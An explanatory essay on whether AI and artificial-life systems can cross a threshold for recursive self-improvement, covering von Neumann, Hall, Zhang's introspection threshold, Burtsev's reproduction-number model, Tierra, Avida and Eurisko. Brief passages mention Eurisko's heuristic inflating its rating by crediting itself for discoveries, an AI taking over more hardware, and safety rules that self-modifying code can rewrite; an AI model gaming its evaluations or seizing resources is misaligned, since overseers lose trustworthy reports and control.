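A program may have all the code and data it needs and still be too weak to improve itself. The best-known argument for such a threshold comes from John von Neumann, who lectured at the University of Illinois in 1949 on machines that build machines. He began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a full description of its product as well as the means to build it. This suggests that complexity falls whenever one machine makes another. But he also observed that living things descend from much simpler ancestors, so complexity must sometimes rise.

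Von Neumann concluded that a machine below a critical size can make only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, a machine can make others at least as complex as itself, and the process can become "explosive".

### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

To show that the decline isn't inevitable, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as switches, girders, muscles and cutters. It carries a tape of instructions and has three units:

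1. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
2. A universal constructor follows the instructions on one copy and builds whatever machine they describe.
3. A controller runs the other two units in turn, attaches the second copy of the tape to the new machine, and cuts it loose.

If the tape describes these three units, the machine builds a complete copy of itself, which can then do the same. The copier can duplicate the tape directly, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need another description inside it, and so on.

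The tape can also describe a fourth unit that does some other job. A random change in that part of the tape leads to a machine with a different fourth unit, and its descendants inherit the change. Over many generations, such changes could produce machines far more complex than the first. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann required inheritable changes to exclude trivial reproduction, such as the growth of crystals. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, his real goal was to find the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection.

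His threshold therefore concerns construction, not intelligence. The universal constructor builds whatever the tape describes and can't compare the quality of designs. New complexity comes from the random changes, which are outside information, so the machine doesn't violate the limit on what a closed system can produce.

Von Neumann guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and said the number depended on how one defined a part. If the parts are powerful enough, the problem disappears. In Python, a program that prints its own code fits in one line of about thirty characters, because string formatting and printing are built into the language.

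*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* makes the idea precise by giving each entity a "generation rank". In most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, but the paper proves that there is a threshold rank for avoiding this decline. Like von Neumann's critical size, the rank measures the power to produce offspring, not how clever they are.

### Hall's "universality"

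Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold. He used "universality" for the level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, which is different from the universality of a machine that can run any program. Human-level intelligence might not be enough. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably build another, but the series might never rise above the human level.

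Hall gave three main arguments against universality:

- *Animals.* Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an AI with the intelligence of a chimpanzee, however long they try. Human learning may have a ceiling too, and people don't experience runaway self-improvement.
- *Past failures.* By 2007, researchers had been trying to build self-improving programs for half a century. The ones that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the general ones "learned" only when someone programmed them. Sceptics called the whole idea the bootstrap fallacy.
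- *Inductive bias.* A stronger bias towards certain patterns makes a learner faster but narrower, so any learner fast enough to be useful has limited generality.

On the other side, he argued that evolution faces the same problem as a self-improving program. It searches for useful structures and builds on them, and each addition increases the number of possibilities it has to search. If this growth always halted progress, evolution would have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows.

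Hall next argued that humans are unique. They have nearly the same genes as chimpanzees, yet in 2007 about as many humans were born every eight hours as there were chimpanzees alive. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours, but Hall wrote that their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. He thought such a large difference in results required a difference in kind, such as a general ability to learn. However, culture could also explain much of the difference in results, since people with modern brains lived for a very long time without writing or science.

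Hall found the argument from science most convincing. Individual researchers have limited time and memory, and tend to become set in their ways. A scientific community is less limited in these respects. Its members start with different assumptions, so it can try many biases and keep those that fit some part of the world. This also answers the objection from inductive bias, since each learner can be narrow if the group isn't. Hall could see no upper limit to what science might learn in the long run, and a group of human-level machines could imitate it.

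He concluded that universality is possible but that an average human mind may fall just short of it. AI systems would have to form a community and reach the level of research scientists, which he associated with an IQ of about 140. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than other writers. Scientists take years to develop a theory, and engineers take more years to apply it. He also estimated that in 2007 only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run even one human-level mind.

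Parts of this forecast haven't held up. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems learned to do well. A community is also much easier to create than he assumed, because developers who have trained one research-level system can run many copies of it. His argument still has some force, since identical copies share the same blind spots and may not explore as widely as a thousand different scientists.

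A fast takeoff also doesn't require universality. A system that became a thousand times better at research and then stopped improving would not be universal in Hall's sense, but it would still far exceed human ability.

### Does a system have to understand itself?

Yampolskiy raises the possibility that any system complex enough to improve itself is too complex to understand itself. A squirrel, for example, can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Greater intelligence might not help, because a more intelligent system is usually more complicated, and the difficulty of understanding it could grow faster than its intelligence. A system might even start out able to analyse itself completely and lose that ability as it improves. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

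He also argues that a complete model of a system would take up all of the system's memory, leaving no room to record what the model predicts. Any extra memory would become part of the system, so the model would have to include that too.

These arguments apply to a system that must have a complete model of itself before it changes anything. A program can improve itself by trial and error without such a model. It can copy itself, change one component of the copy, run both versions on the same tests, and keep the better one. Evolution produced the human brain without any understanding of how it works, and programmers can train a neural network without knowing what most of its numbers do. Yampolskiy himself cites researchers who argue that programs will have to reprogram themselves by experiment because proving each change correct is intractable.

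Understanding still matters because it reduces the number of trials. Suppose one change in a thousand is an improvement and each test takes a minute. The program will find an improvement about every 17 hours. If only one change in a million helps, or if one in a thousand helps but each test takes most of a day, finding an improvement will take nearly two years. A system that understands itself slightly better makes better guesses and finds improvements slightly sooner. On this view, there is no sharp point at which self-improvement becomes possible, although below some level it would be too slow to matter.

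Self-improvement by trial and error works only as well as the tests used to evaluate each new version. Yampolskiy warns that small bugs that don't affect performance at first could accumulate over many versions until the system breaks down or starts to misjudge its successors. A system that relied on test scores would miss such bugs, though one that understood its own code might notice them.

### The "introspection threshold"

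Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold for language models based on von Neumann's. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with what they call introspection, the ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct faults.

Their construction uses a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Let f be any procedure that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. In effect, a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own code. Zhang and colleagues build f from three steps:

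1. A simulator runs a given program for at most T steps and records what happens.
2. An evaluator V judges the record.
3. A modifier M uses the verdict to produce a new version of the program.

Applying the theorem to this f gives a program that simulates itself, evaluates the result and writes its own successor. The simulation must be limited to T steps because simulating a program that never stops would never finish. The limit also avoids an endless nesting of self-models.

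They then prove several results about such programs. The first, which they call completeness, is that a chain of rewrites can turn an introspective program into any other program, and that every part of its code can be changed. A corollary is that a safety rule written into the code can't be permanent unless something outside the program enforces it. But completeness doesn't show that the program will improve, because the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that searches blindly, going through all possible texts in order.

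For the second result, Zhang and colleagues prove that a system that can make any edit to any part of its code and still work afterwards must contain a compact description of itself and a mechanism for expanding it, much like von Neumann's tape and constructor. To make an edit that changes nothing, the system has to output its entire code. It can't store a full copy of its code within that code, because a part is always shorter than the whole, so it must generate the code from a description.

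This proof assumes that the system is self-contained, so nobody supplies it with its own code, and directed, meaning that it computes each change itself. Without the first assumption, the requirement is trivial to meet on an ordinary computer, where any program can open the file that contains its own code. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a system isn't fully autonomous. That is true, but a system that depends on a file reader can still improve very quickly. The theorem also covers only systems that can change every part of themselves, and a program that can rewrite only most of its code could still achieve a great deal.

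The second assumption excludes random mutation, which Zhang and colleagues place below the threshold and associate with decline. This fits badly with their own account of von Neumann, in which random changes to the tape, together with selection, lead to more sophisticated machines. The theorem does allow outside rewards to replace the system's own evaluator, but the system still needs access to its code to make the changes. So the trial-and-error reply to Yampolskiy still holds, although a system that relies on outside rewards is not autonomous in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

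If V accepts only changes that come with a proof of higher expected reward, and M searches for such proofs, the program makes exactly the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. It has the same guarantee, and its search is just as impractically slow.

Zhang and colleagues also review experiments on language models and find only "quasi-introspection":

| Ability | Their assessment of current language models |
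|---|---|
| Knowing what they can and can't do | Partial |
| Predicting their own behaviour | Weak |
| Detecting their own errors | Unreliable |
| Using self-knowledge to improve | Shallow, with gains that stop after a few rounds |

The evidence on self-prediction is mixed. In one 2025 study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had some access to its own internal workings. Another study tested 21 models on grammar and found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-knowledge is weak partly because a model has no established way to read or control its own weights, which are far too large to fit in the text it can consider at once. They also suggest that a model learns to talk about its own uncertainty from human writing, so what it says about itself may have little to do with its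 internal workings.

They don't claim that Kleene's theorem shows that current models are below the threshold, and they leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. The conjecture would fail if a system with poor self-knowledge kept getting better at improving itself. Experiments that give weak and strong models the same self-improvement task can partly test this.

### Feedback gain

So far the proposed thresholds have all been properties of the starting system. The threshold may instead be a property of the process, in which case what matters is how much each improvement helps with the next. Feedback gain, r, is the size of the next improvement that one improvement makes possible, as a ratio. If the first improvement has size 1, the second has size r, the third r², and so on. When r is below 1, the total is

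1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Feedback gain | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

For the compiler that Yampolskiy describes, a gain of 20 per cent is followed by one of only 3 per cent, so r is 0.15 and improvement soon stalls. The total improvement can still be large when r is below 1, since the gains eventually add up to ten times the first one at r = 0.9 and a hundred times at r = 0.99. It can also be hard to tell whether r is above or below 1. After five rounds, the total is 4.1 times the first gain at r = 0.9 and 6.1 times at r = 1.1, and a few noisy measurements might not distinguish the two.

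A high level of ability doesn't guarantee a high r. A highly capable system that has already made every improvement it knows how to make could have a gain near zero, while a much weaker one with many easy improvements left could have a gain above 1 for a time.

The formula assumes that r stays the same, which it probably wouldn't. The philosophers David Chalmers and David Thorstad disagree about how such growth would go. If r is always below 1 but approaches 1, the total can grow without limit. This happens with improvements of size 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, though it takes more than 12,000 of them to reach a total of 10. The formula also leaves out how long each round takes, so a process with r = 1.1 could take centuries if each round took several years.

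### When each step is harder than the last

The technology writer Ramez Naam has argued that r would soon fall below 1 because minds become harder to design as they become more intelligent. He calculates that if the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. An AI with intelligence 2 can solve a design problem of difficulty 2, which yields a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4.

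By the same rule, though, the original team, with intelligence 1, could only have designed a mind of intelligence 1, so it could not have built the AI in the example. A follow-up post by Naam avoids this by assuming that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If difficulty still grows as the square of the new mind's intelligence, a mind of intelligence x can design one of intelligence 2√x. Starting from 1, the series runs 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7, 3.8 and approaches 4. Each mind in the series designs one more intelligent than itself, but the improvements shrink, and near the limit each is about half the size of the one before.

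Gwern Branwen makes three replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The first is that an AI can always copy itself, so it never has to settle for a successor that is 70 per cent as intelligent. This answers Naam's first example but not the second, in which the improvements shrink.

Another reply is that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, but a more capable AI could earn, build or take over more hardware. In Naam's second model, if computing power doubled every round and designing ability rose in proportion, each mind would be exactly twice as intelligent as the last. If computing power doubled only once, the limit would rise from 4 to 8. So the model's limit comes partly from its assumption about hardware. However, real factories and power stations take time to build, and more computers don't always speed up research in proportion.

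Gwern's third reply is that self-improvement doesn't have to continue forever to produce a singularity, as long as it stops far above human level. Even Naam's series ends with a mind four times as intelligent as the entire team that started it. Brains also seem to show diminishing returns. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't eleven times as clever, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Evolution still produced a species that changed the whole planet. Small advantages can also have large effects in competition. A chess player who wins 94 per cent of games against a rival will win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches.

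Nobody knows whether difficulty grows as the square of intelligence. Naam uses the square by analogy with computational chemistry, where the fastest methods scale that way, and thinks the true relationship could be exponential.

### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts the benefits of feedback and the growing difficulty into one model. The improving system is a whole research operation, which may include people. Its ability, x, measures how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Three quantities determine whether an improvement leads to larger ones:

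- *Recursive gain, a,* is how much an increase in ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way.
- *Operational closure, χ,* is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- *Frontier hardening, σ,* is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as ability rises.

Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

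R_AI = χa/σ.

Suppose a small improvement would make later research 10 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain is realised, leaving 5 per cent. If the same improvement makes further progress 4 per cent harder, R_AI is 5/4, or 1.25. Burtsev proves that the effect of a small extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle when R_AI is above 1 and dies away when it is below 1. The proof assumes that the three quantities change slowly compared with the growth or decay of that effect.

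In the basic model, spending more money or computing power makes progress faster without changing R_AI, because it speeds up both the feedback and the hardening. Fast progress is therefore no proof of self-amplification, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look quite ordinary. (More computing power can raise R_AI indirectly, for example by removing a bottleneck in testing.)

The delay τ between an improvement and its effect on research also limits the speed. However much computing power is available, the effect of an extra improvement can't grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ. With a delay of six months and R_AI at 2, the effect doubles every six months at best. With R_AI at 1.1, doubling takes more than three and a half years. A takeoff within days or weeks would need a very high R_AI or a much shorter delay.

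Burtsev illustrated the model with scenarios on a scale where today's ability is 0 and the limit of current methods is 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure based on expert surveys. In the scenarios, the delay is six months, and closure starts at one half and rises with ability. The peak values of R_AI below follow from Burtsev's formulas.

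| Recursive gain, a | Peak R_AI | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ for a real laboratory, so these scenarios are not forecasts. They do show how sensitive the outcome is to these quantities, and that feedback too weak to amplify itself can still bring superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In every scenario R_AI eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder and harder near the limit, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another period of growth.

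Burtsev concludes that the start of self-amplification isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence, but ability can still matter. When a is 3, R_AI starts at 0.75, rises above 1 about 11 per cent of the way to the limit, and falls below 1 again at about 30 per cent, so self-amplification requires a minimum ability, which is well below AGI. When a is 6, R_AI starts at 1.5, so today's ability is already enough. When a is 0.5, no level of ability is enough. In this model, self-amplification can therefore begin below human level, but whether it does depends on numbers that nobody has yet measured.

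Burtsev also extends the model to several research groups that learn from one another. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own and gain 0.25 from each of the other two. None could sustain the process alone, but the network's reproduction number is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. A community like Hall's could therefore pass the threshold even if every member was below it.

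## Can simple programs that copy and mutate themselves become intelligent?

Evolution is the only process known to have started with almost nothing and produced intelligence, and programmers have run versions of it on computers since the 1950s. In June 2008, Mahoney argued on the SL4 list that if recursive self-improvement is possible, programmers should be able to build a small simulated world in which agents far below human intelligence improve themselves, and he asked for an example. The agents had to judge for themselves which of their offspring were better, which ruled out random mutation followed by an outside test of fitness. He also ruled out any outside advice on how to improve. He knew of no such model, and asked why, without one, anyone should believe that humans are on the threshold of recursive self-improvement.

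### A contest between parent and child

Five days later, Mahoney (2008) tried to design such a model himself, using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, an agent could make a randomly changed copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die. But he noted that a changed copy might not accept the rules and might kill its opponent after losing its queen. Also, if the agents ever solved chess completely, they could not improve further.

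Factoring larger and larger numbers has no such ceiling. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and people believe it is only because many have failed to find a fast method. Even when a type of problem is hard in general, many instances are easy. Mahoney argued that choosing the hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them.

In Mahoney's final candidate, the agents make up the problems. A parent makes a modified copy of itself, including its memories. The parent and child then give each other problems whose answers are easy to check, and the loser dies. The winner should on average be slightly more intelligent than the loser. Mahoney thought this might be simple enough to test in software, but he suspected it would fail because the child is on average less intelligent than its parent, and the contest may be too crude to make up for that.

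A hypothetical example shows how serious this flaw is. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is an improvement, each of the other 999 does as much harm as the improvement does good, and the more intelligent agent wins 60 per cent of contests. Over 1,000 contests between parent and child, about 400 inferior children will replace their parents, while the one superior child has only a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Longer contests would help. If the more intelligent agent has a 60 per cent chance of winning on each problem, it will win a contest of about 230 problems 999 times in 1,000, which is just enough to stop the decline.

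Running the contest for longer would not make it a better test of intelligence. An agent can multiply two large primes and ask its opponent to factor the product. It may win this way without being better at anything else.

### Core War and Tierra

Other researchers dropped Mahoney's condition and let the environment determine which programs survive. An early setting was Core War, a game that the computer scientist A. K. Dewdney introduced in 1984. Players write programs that share one computer memory and are designed to stop each other from running. The simplest, called Imp, is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself to the next memory location. The programs don't mutate, so all improvement comes from the players.

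In 1990 Steen Rasmussen and colleagues built a similar world, Coreworld, in which programs do change at random. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that copiers only two instructions long often took over. When the researchers added a more complex copier, its own copying caused mutations that eventually wiped it out.

The ecologist Thomas Ray gave his programs more protection in Tierra, a system he describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Each program has its own block of memory, and other programs can read and run the code in it but can't write to it. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is nearly full, the system deletes programs, usually the oldest and those that have made the most errors. It also flips bits at random, mostly during copying.

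Ray wrote one ancestor program, 80 instructions long. At 5 bits per instruction, that is 400 bits, not counting the simulator. He gave it only the ability to find its own beginning and end, work out its length, reserve a block of memory of that size, and copy itself there.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. One arose when a single bit changed, turning the label of the ancestor's copying routine into the label that marks the end of the program. A program with this change calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions. Its offspring have no copying routine, but they can run the one in a neighbour.

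Programs with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and parasites with 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Some programs with 80 instructions took over the parasites' processors and used them to copy their own code, which drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs with 61 instructions could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and cheats with 27 instructions evolved that exploited them.

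Ray designed none of this, but it didn't continue indefinitely. *Macro-Evolution* describes runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions that gave no advantage to short or long programs. Program lengths stayed in the eighties for at least 178 million instructions, then jumped to between about 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions and stayed in that range.

The programs grew longer without becoming more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured how much of each program's code mattered by estimating how many different programs would interact in the same way with the others in the run. By this measure, the ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while a 397-instruction program that appeared much later contained about 34. Over a run of six billion instructions, program lengths rose as high as 526, but the extra code was mostly junk and complexity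 showed no sign of increasing.

One possible explanation is the limit on closed systems. Tierra gets its mutations from a pseudorandom generator, so its entire history follows from its starting code. Standish (2006) argued that this limits the complexity of its programs. He replaced the generator with one that draws on unpredictable physical events inside the computer, but complexity still did not keep growing. The best run produced a program nearly twice as complex as the ancestor within its first 50 million steps, but after 4.1 billion steps only simple programs appeared.

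The limit probably never held Tierra back. It depends on the complexity of everything Tierra starts with, including the simulator, whose code is far longer than the few hundred bits in the evolved programs, so those programs could have grown much more. A more likely obstacle, reported by Standish, is that such systems quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Once a program in Tierra can copy itself and survive its neighbours, there is little else for it to get better at.

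### Copying and improving

Tierra also shows that copying faster is not the same as becoming more capable. In Ray's earliest experiments, every program got the same share of processor time, which favoured short ones. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported that the smallest program to evolve had only 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Selection rewarded only fast copying, and it removed most of the programs' code.

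Rapid growth in the number of copies is not evidence of self-improvement. A population that doubles every minute grows from one program to a billion in half an hour, even if no program in it changes. SQL Slammer, a 376-byte worm, spread across the internet within minutes in 2003 and never improved. Copies can help with research if each can already do some of it, but the programs in Tierra could not do any.

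### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

If a simple environment was the problem, a richer one should allow more complex programs to evolve. Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for solving logic problems. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but couldn't solve any logic problems. The program had 50 instructions and needed only 15 of them to copy itself.

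The hardest task was a function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and marks each position where they agree. The programs' only built-in logic operation was NAND, and computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, connected correctly. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions. They rewarded programs for performing EQU or any of eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder ones.

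| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of about 21 million each compared with 12 million. There are about 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so 21 million blind attempts had almost no chance of success. Rewards for simpler functions preserved partial solutions that later programs could build on. Suppose a function needs five parts, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. Getting all five at once takes about 10¹⁵ tries, but getting them one at a time, with a reward for each, takes about 5,000.

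No particular intermediate step was essential, and fitness didn't always rise along the way. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the mutation just before EQU appeared left the program unable to do NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first program that could do EQU, the program could no longer do EQU.

Programs in Avida evolved the ability to do the tasks on the researchers' list. The list also limited their progress, because a program that can do all nine tasks gets no reward for a tenth. The list is short, but it is outside information, and people chose the tasks so that each helped with others. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) later added parasites that infect a host by performing the same logic function as the host. A host then benefits from switching to functions that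 its parasites can't perform, so part of the pressure to become more complex comes from other programs, although the researchers still chose the nine functions.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with an ancestor that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether self-copying programs could arise without a human-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The language was a version of Brainfuck in which programs can overwrite themselves, and only ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands. At each step, the computer joined two programs chosen at random end to end, ran the result for a limited time, and separated the halves, with no reward for copying.

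In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely there at the start, since only three of 1,000 shorter runs had a takeover within 128 rounds. Mutation wasn't necessary, as about half of the runs with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings still had a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

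A follow-up from the same Google team has changed that conclusion. The original experiments detected copiers only after they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognises a single copier and used it to compare the soup with a computer that only generates random programs.

| Method | Programs tested before the first copier, on average |
|---|---|
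| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Soup of interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, with bytes as common as those the soup writes just before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the positions for reading and writing exactly one program apart. With this small amount of human insight, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup. Even randomly mutating one byte in 200 at each step found copiers faster than the soup did if the new bytes came from the best distribution, but it was much slower than the soup if all byte values were equally likely. A copier still needs interaction to spread, but interaction is not an especially powerful way to find one. *Self-replication and Computational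 Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

How easily copiers arise depends on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant allowed one of 25 bytes. Neither SUBLEQ nor the variant produced a copier in billions of executions, although copiers spread quickly when the researchers put one in. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random attempt would have a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of success.

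These experiments show that evolution can start from almost no code if the language makes copying easy. After that, the programs mostly got better at copying. In a soup based on the Z80, a real microprocessor, more efficient copiers replaced earlier ones, but no program is reported to have learned to do anything else. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes another limit: the interpreter that runs the programs never changes. Much earlier, Nils Barricelli filled a computer's memory with numbers that could copy themselves, and he set the rules of reproduction and mutation, which he called norms, for each experiment.

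### Eurisko

Most blind mutations are useless, so a program that could learn which changes to try should do much better. Douglas Lenat built such a program, Eurisko, between 1976 and the early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation is useful, look at its extreme cases", and could apply them to other heuristics as well as to its subject matter. It came closer than any other early program to recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense.

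Lenat's previous program, AM, had rediscovered many ideas in elementary mathematics by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code. It stalled because it couldn't invent heuristics for the new areas it reached. The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject to explore, but as Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), the changes that had worked on mathematical ideas almost always turned good heuristics into useless ones.

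Lenat decided that AM had depended on a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics. The two are closely related, so a small change to a Lisp function often gives another meaningful mathematical function. But a heuristic written in Lisp is a long piece of code, and a small change usually breaks it. Lenat therefore designed a language that divides each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that changing one part usually gives a sensible variant. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) considers this need for a close link between a representation's form and its meaning one of the main lessons of Eurisko.

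Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game about futuristic fleets, with more than a hundred pages of rules and a budget of a trillion credits per player. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, looked for rules that explained why one had won, and used these rules to design the next fleets. Most human players entered about 20 large ships. Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. After the organisers changed the rules, Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

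Eurisko needed a lot of help to win. It ran for 1,300 hours, and every 12 hours or so Lenat removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40, and said neither could have won alone. He also said Eurisko had mainly found loopholes in the rules, which would be of little use to a real navy.

In mathematics, Eurisko produced about 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours of running, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that so many great minds had already explored elementary mathematics that there was little left to find by simple methods. He also let Eurisko modify the code that controlled it, but this "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to its poor grasp of programming.

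Eurisko also had the problem that Mahoney later ran into when he tried to let agents judge themselves. One of its heuristics earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, even though the heuristic had contributed nothing. Lenat had to step in.

Lenat's account suggests that a self-improving program needs a language in which small changes are often useful, and that people had to supply most of this language. Hall saw a more general limit, writing that genetic programming, which evolves code by mutation and selection, had reached the same ceiling as AM and Eurisko because the search becomes too large as programs become more complex. Eurisko's new heuristics evidently didn't make the next ones easy enough to find, so its feedback gain was probably below 1.

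### Chaitin's mathematical model

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin devised a model in which evolution provably never stalls, and presented it to general readers in *Proving Darwin* (2012). The model has one organism at a time, a program that prints a single whole number and stops. The larger the number, the fitter the program. A mutation is itself a program, which reads the current organism and writes a new one, and shorter mutations are more likely. If the new organism prints a larger number, it replaces the old one.

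Fitness at this task has no upper limit. Let B(N) be the largest number that any program of N bits can print before it stops. B(N) grows faster than any function a program can compute, and an organism needs about N bits of information to reach it. Organisms must therefore keep getting more complex to become fitter. Chaitin compared how many mutations three methods would have to try before reaching B(N).

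| Method | Mutations tried | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search, which starts afresh each time | about 2^N | about 10³⁰ |
| Cumulative evolution | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Ideal design, with the best mutations in the best order | about N | about 100 |

Evolution does almost as well as design because organisms can store an estimate of one useful number, the probability that a random program eventually stops. The first N binary digits of this probability are enough to work out which programs of up to N bits stop, and so to find B(N). A mutation can raise the estimate by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The organism prints a larger number than before if the new estimate is still too low, and runs forever if it is too high. An ideal designer tries the increases in order and learns one digit each time. In evolution, the right increase has to come up by chance, but the wait for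 it grows only slightly faster than the position of the digit, so the total wait is a little more than N².

The model works only because an oracle rejects every mutation that would run forever, which no program can do in all cases. The oracle also supplies the new complexity, since each of its verdicts can add up to one bit of information that the organism could not have computed. Without it, the usual limits on programs would apply. The table also counts mutations, not computing time, and the organisms soon take too long for any computer to run. Chaitin's theorem supports the lesson of Avida, that keeping partial successes can replace an exponential search with a fairly short one. But it doesn't show that a real computer could evolve intelligence, because nothing real can do what the oracle does.

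### The price of biological evolution

Life on Earth evolved intelligence without an oracle or a list of tasks, which shows that copying, variation and selection can be enough, given a rich environment and enough time. This process also had long plateaus. Standish notes that individual organisms hardly became more complex during the first two billion years of life, so a plateau in Tierra doesn't prove that its programs would never have evolved further.

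Researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mainly on how detailed the neurons had to be. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated a total of about 10⁴¹ operations. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over about 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed about 10⁴ operations per second.

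Cotra's total is about 10¹⁴ times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in about 20 years, though that growth would need enormous amounts of money and electricity. Standish's longest Tierra runs, at 10¹⁰ instructions, fell short of Cotra's total by a factor of about 10³¹. They provide little evidence about what evolution could do at that scale, although a larger computer alone would not have made Tierra's environment richer.

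These estimates could be much too high, because much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems and digestion, while engineers could select for intelligence directly. The estimates could also be too low, because they cover only nervous systems. Simulating a world for the animals to live in might take far more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

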